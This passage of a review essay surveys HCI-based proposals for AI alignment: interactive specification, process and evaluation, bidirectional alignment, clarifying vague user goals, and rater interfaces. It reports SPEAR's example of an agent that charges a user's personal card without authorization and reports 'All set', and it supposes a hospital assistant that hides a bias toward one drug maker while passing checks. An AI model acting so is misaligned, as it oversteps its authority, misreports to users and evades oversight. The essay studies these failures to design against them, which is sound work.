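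A developer who collects ratings might ask an HCI researcher how to lay out the comparisons, or how many one person can judge. Hullman suspects that psychophysics and decision science have more to offer than HCI on such questions, and that machine-learning researchers could probably answer them alone. HCI researchers are more valuable for their habit of studying what different groups of people need. Hullman expects that applying this habit to models that people use would mean rethinking nearly everything about them. At the hospital, for example, HCI researchers might spend a month on the ward before anyone rated an answer.

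Hullman sees little incentive for machine-learning researchers to work this way, so she puts the burden on HCI researchers to learn machine learning and publish at its conferences. When a reader asked for cases in which a team had to start again because of an HCI perspective, Hullman found the question hard to answer, because HCI researchers usually study users before building anything. The nearest example was a display for experts on disease outbreaks. Its designers had expected to show statistical uncertainty, but found that differences in data quality between places mattered more.

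### Agreeing on the goal, the process and the result

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) offers designers a more practical approach. All five researchers have worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and one, Martin Wattenberg, already belonged to both research communities. The paper starts from two gaps that the designer Donald Norman described: a user has to work out how to tell a computer what to do, and then whether the computer did it. People using older software choose an operation, such as deleting a word, whereas people using current AI describe a result and leave the operations to the system. The paper therefore divides the interaction into three parts, using the example of a user who types "Write a TODO app."

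| Part | What the user and the AI agree on | What a coding assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What to produce | Say that it will write the app in JavaScript and HTML, and that users will be able to add and delete items |
| Process | How to produce it | Name the libraries and coding style it will use |
| Evaluation | Whether the result is right | Explain the code and run it where the user can safely try it |

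A user who wanted a phone app can object before the assistant writes any code, and someone learning to program can ask to write part of it. When the app is finished, checking that it works is easier than understanding the code. Terry and colleagues want the assistant to seek agreement before taking an action that is costly, dangerous or impossible to undo, but not before every action, because correcting a minor mistake afterward is often faster.

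The process is often the hardest part to agree on, because models do not work the way people do. Terry and colleagues suggest giving users a simplified stand-in for the model's process, which they can control. In a spreadsheet tool by Liu and colleagues, a model writes code, and a program translates that code into plain-language steps. The user edits the steps, and the model writes new code from them. Study participants found that the steps helped them understand and debug the code.

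Because the program follows fixed rules, the steps are guaranteed to match the code, but they do not explain why the model wrote the code that way. Users would lose this guarantee if a model wrote the steps.

*SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) extends these three parts to agents. In its example, an agent booking a flight finds that the company's payment account has expired. It charges the user's personal card instead and reports, "Your flight is booked. All set." The user has the flight but never authorized that payment. Anthropic's classifier sometimes made the same mistake of treating a request as consent.

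Long and Chilton also add two parts for repeated use, which cover what the agent should carry over from earlier tasks and how users should adjust their trust. A user who accepts the personal card a few more times for convenience may find that it has become the default. *Alignment Games* (2026) focuses on specification and proposes interfaces that let users inspect and revise the model's interpretation of a request.

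### People adapting to AI

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) treats human adaptation as half of the alignment problem. The first direction, aligning AI to humans, covers the usual work of choosing values, training models to follow them and testing the result. The second, aligning humans to AI, means helping people understand, criticize and work with AI, and studying how AI changes them.

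To see what researchers had covered, the team started with 34,213 papers, mainly from HCI, language-processing and machine-learning conferences between January 2019 and January 2024. They narrowed these to 2,136 using keywords, and then to 411 using six research questions.

Most papers on specifying values for AI relied on explicit feedback, such as ratings, and few inferred values from people's behavior. Automatic tests were much more common than evaluation by people. On the human side, many researchers had tried to explain individual AI decisions, but few had taught people general skills for using and questioning AI. Most studies of collaboration assumed that the AI was less capable than the person, the assumption alignment researchers most want to drop.

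Machine-learning researchers mostly collected ratings, rankings and text from people to train models. HCI researchers also collected sketches and location data, and analyzed them to understand the people who produced them.

The review by Shen and colleagues cannot show how much attention researchers give to hidden aims. They excluded studies without interaction between people and AI, and they examined models' outputs but not the models' internal representations. They also searched mostly conference papers, so they missed much alignment research.

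*Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) brought the argument to NeurIPS, the kind of conference Hullman had recommended. It identified long-term interaction, models of human values, and mutual understanding as the main gaps.

Adapting to AI can also make people worse off. People have adapted when they stop checking the medication doses an AI assistant recommends after a month of correct ones, or when they come to trust an assistant that flatters them. Long and Chilton therefore count adaptation as alignment only when people's expectations match what the system can do. Any proposal of this kind needs that condition, because otherwise overreliance would count as success.

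### Users who do not yet know what they want

The most detailed diagnosis is *Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem*, by Jo, De Simone and colleagues at MIT (2026). The paper argues that users often write a prompt before they have worked out what they want, so a model that treats the prompt as a complete statement of intent serves them badly. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to carry water and falls asleep, and the broom floods the room. The comparison is slightly off because Mickey knew he did not want a flood, while the users in the paper have no clear aim for a model to discover.

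One user asks an AI to draft a personal statement for an application. Jo and colleagues argue that people make such requests too early because they prefer quick results to planning, don't realize the AI could help in other ways, and can't put much of what they want into words. Developers make this worse by training models to answer the prompt as written and by offering a single text box.

The applicant may then spend longer fixing the draft than thinking first would have taken, or stay close to its structure when a different story would have been better. In other cases, the user is satisfied with an answer that doesn't help for long. Someone who is burned out may ask for productivity tips, get good ones, and need help again a week later.

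Jo and colleagues propose that the model choose among four actions at each turn:

- suggest other kinds of help, such as an interview about the applicant's experiences
- ask for missing information
- help the user work out a goal, for instance by breaking the task into parts
- write the answer, once the goal is clear enough

They describe the choice as a policy $\pi(a_t \mid x_{1:t})$, which selects an action $a_t$ based on everything the model has seen up to turn $t$. A second step determines what to say, such as which question to ask. For tasks with a familiar structure, the model would also identify the type of task and the stages people usually go through, estimate which stage the user has reached, and offer help suited to that stage.

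A simple case shows the tradeoff. Let $p$ be the probability that the model has understood the request, $D$ the time a wrong draft wastes, and $c$ the time a question takes. If the answer would clear up any misunderstanding, the model should ask whenever

$$(1-p)\,D > c$$

If a wrong draft wastes 30 minutes and a question takes one minute, asking saves time on average once the chance of a misunderstanding exceeds about 3 percent. But a company that trains on ratings given right after each reply will capture the user's annoyance at the question and miss most of the wasted half hour. The rule also assumes that the user knows the answer. If the applicant doesn't, the model has to help them work it out, which is where Jo and colleagues depart from existing methods.

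They object that machine-learning researchers assume users know exactly what they want. They tried CollabLLM and STaR-GATE, two methods that train models to collaborate or ask questions, on realistic conversations. They found that such methods mostly try to clarify what the user meant. They judged the responses themselves and did not test them on users.

They criticize HCI for using methods that do not scale. HCI researchers take human biases seriously, but often build an interface for one activity, such as coding or brainstorming, and test it on a small sample. The criticism about sample size does not apply to all of this research, since the apartment experiments had 3,800 participants. The criticism about narrow tools is fairer, because most people use one general chatbot for all kinds of problems.

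Jo and colleagues concede that specialized tools often work better. They also admit that prompts are very weak evidence of what a user is thinking, so a general model may struggle to provide the same help.

An alignment researcher would add that a model can influence the goals it helps people form. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, analysts usually followed an agent's randomly assigned preference. The applicant, who has no firm view yet, might be even easier to steer. Jo and colleagues propose measuring how closely the final text resembles the model's first suggestion. Researchers could combine this measure with randomly assigned preferences to find out how much of the applicant's eventual goal came from the model.

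### Interfaces for the people who rate answers

*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) focuses on the people whose feedback trains a model. Shi divides feedback collection into five steps: choosing which outputs to show, turning them into a readable form, displaying them, letting people explore them, and recording people's judgments. Shi uses these steps to compare six interfaces. The three that represent standard practice, including the one behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, have no interactive display.

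Even simple design choices affect how many comparisons raters provide. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so ranking nine answers produces 36.

Shi helped build two of the other interfaces. One groups similar behaviors of a simulated agent so that raters can compare whole groups at once. The other, DxHF, uses a language model to break two answers into separate claims and draws links between claims that match. If only one answer mentioned the patient's kidneys, that claim would have no link, and a rater might notice the omission. The rater still depends on the language model to extract that claim, and the display will not reveal the omission if both answers leave out the kidneys.

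### When a model hides its aims

These proposals are least able to handle a powerful AI system whose goal conflicts with people's goals and that is clever enough to manipulate them to achieve it. A reader of Hullman's post raised this case and could not see how better interface design would address it. Hullman answered that HCI covers much more than the interface, but agreed that HCI would not solve many of the specific problems that machine-learning researchers call alignment.

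The reader's objection is sound. Suppose the hospital assistant had learned to favor one manufacturer's drugs, but only when several drugs were defensible. It could still restate the physician's request correctly, describe a sensible process and cite real guidelines, and so do well on all three of Terry's parts. No single conversation would reveal the bias, but an audit of the model or statistics on thousands of prescriptions might.

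Terry and colleagues leave deceptive AI outside their scope. They also say that for sufficiently advanced systems, it may be impossible to fully close the gap between user and AI on any of the three parts. Shen and colleagues discuss AI that deliberately misleads people, and suggest comparing its statements with its internal activity. They liken this to a polygraph, which compares a person's statements with bodily signals. Polygraphs are poor lie detectors, so the comparison gives little reason for confidence in the method.

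*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) makes a more modest case than Gilbert's. It argues that research on interaction does not replace research on autonomous systems, and that the boundary between the two is becoming harder to maintain. That seems right, and research on autonomous systems can't replace research on interaction either. For example, a model with no hidden aims could still give the applicant a polished draft that tells the wrong story.

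### Which proposals have been tested?

Most of these proposals are still frameworks. They can help researchers find gaps, but a framework that describes existing systems well does not show that a new system built from it would work better.

| Proposal | What it provides | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Gilbert | An argument | No experiment |
| Terry and colleagues | Three parts of interactive alignment | Analysis of existing tools, including one that Liu and colleagues tested with users |
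| Shen and colleagues | Two directions of alignment | A review of 411 papers, but no test of the framework |
| Jo and colleagues | Four actions and ways to measure them | Examples from two existing methods, without a user study |
| Danqing Shi | Five steps for collecting feedback | Two working interfaces, one of which reduced raters' work without lowering quality |
| Long and Chilton | Five principles for agents | No experiment |

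Shi's interfaces are the easiest for alignment researchers to adopt, because developers can train models directly on the judgments the interfaces collect. To test DxHF, researchers could train one model on ratings collected with it and another on ratings of plain side-by-side text. They could then repeat the measurement by Wen and colleagues to see whether evaluators accept fewer wrong answers from the model trained on DxHF ratings.
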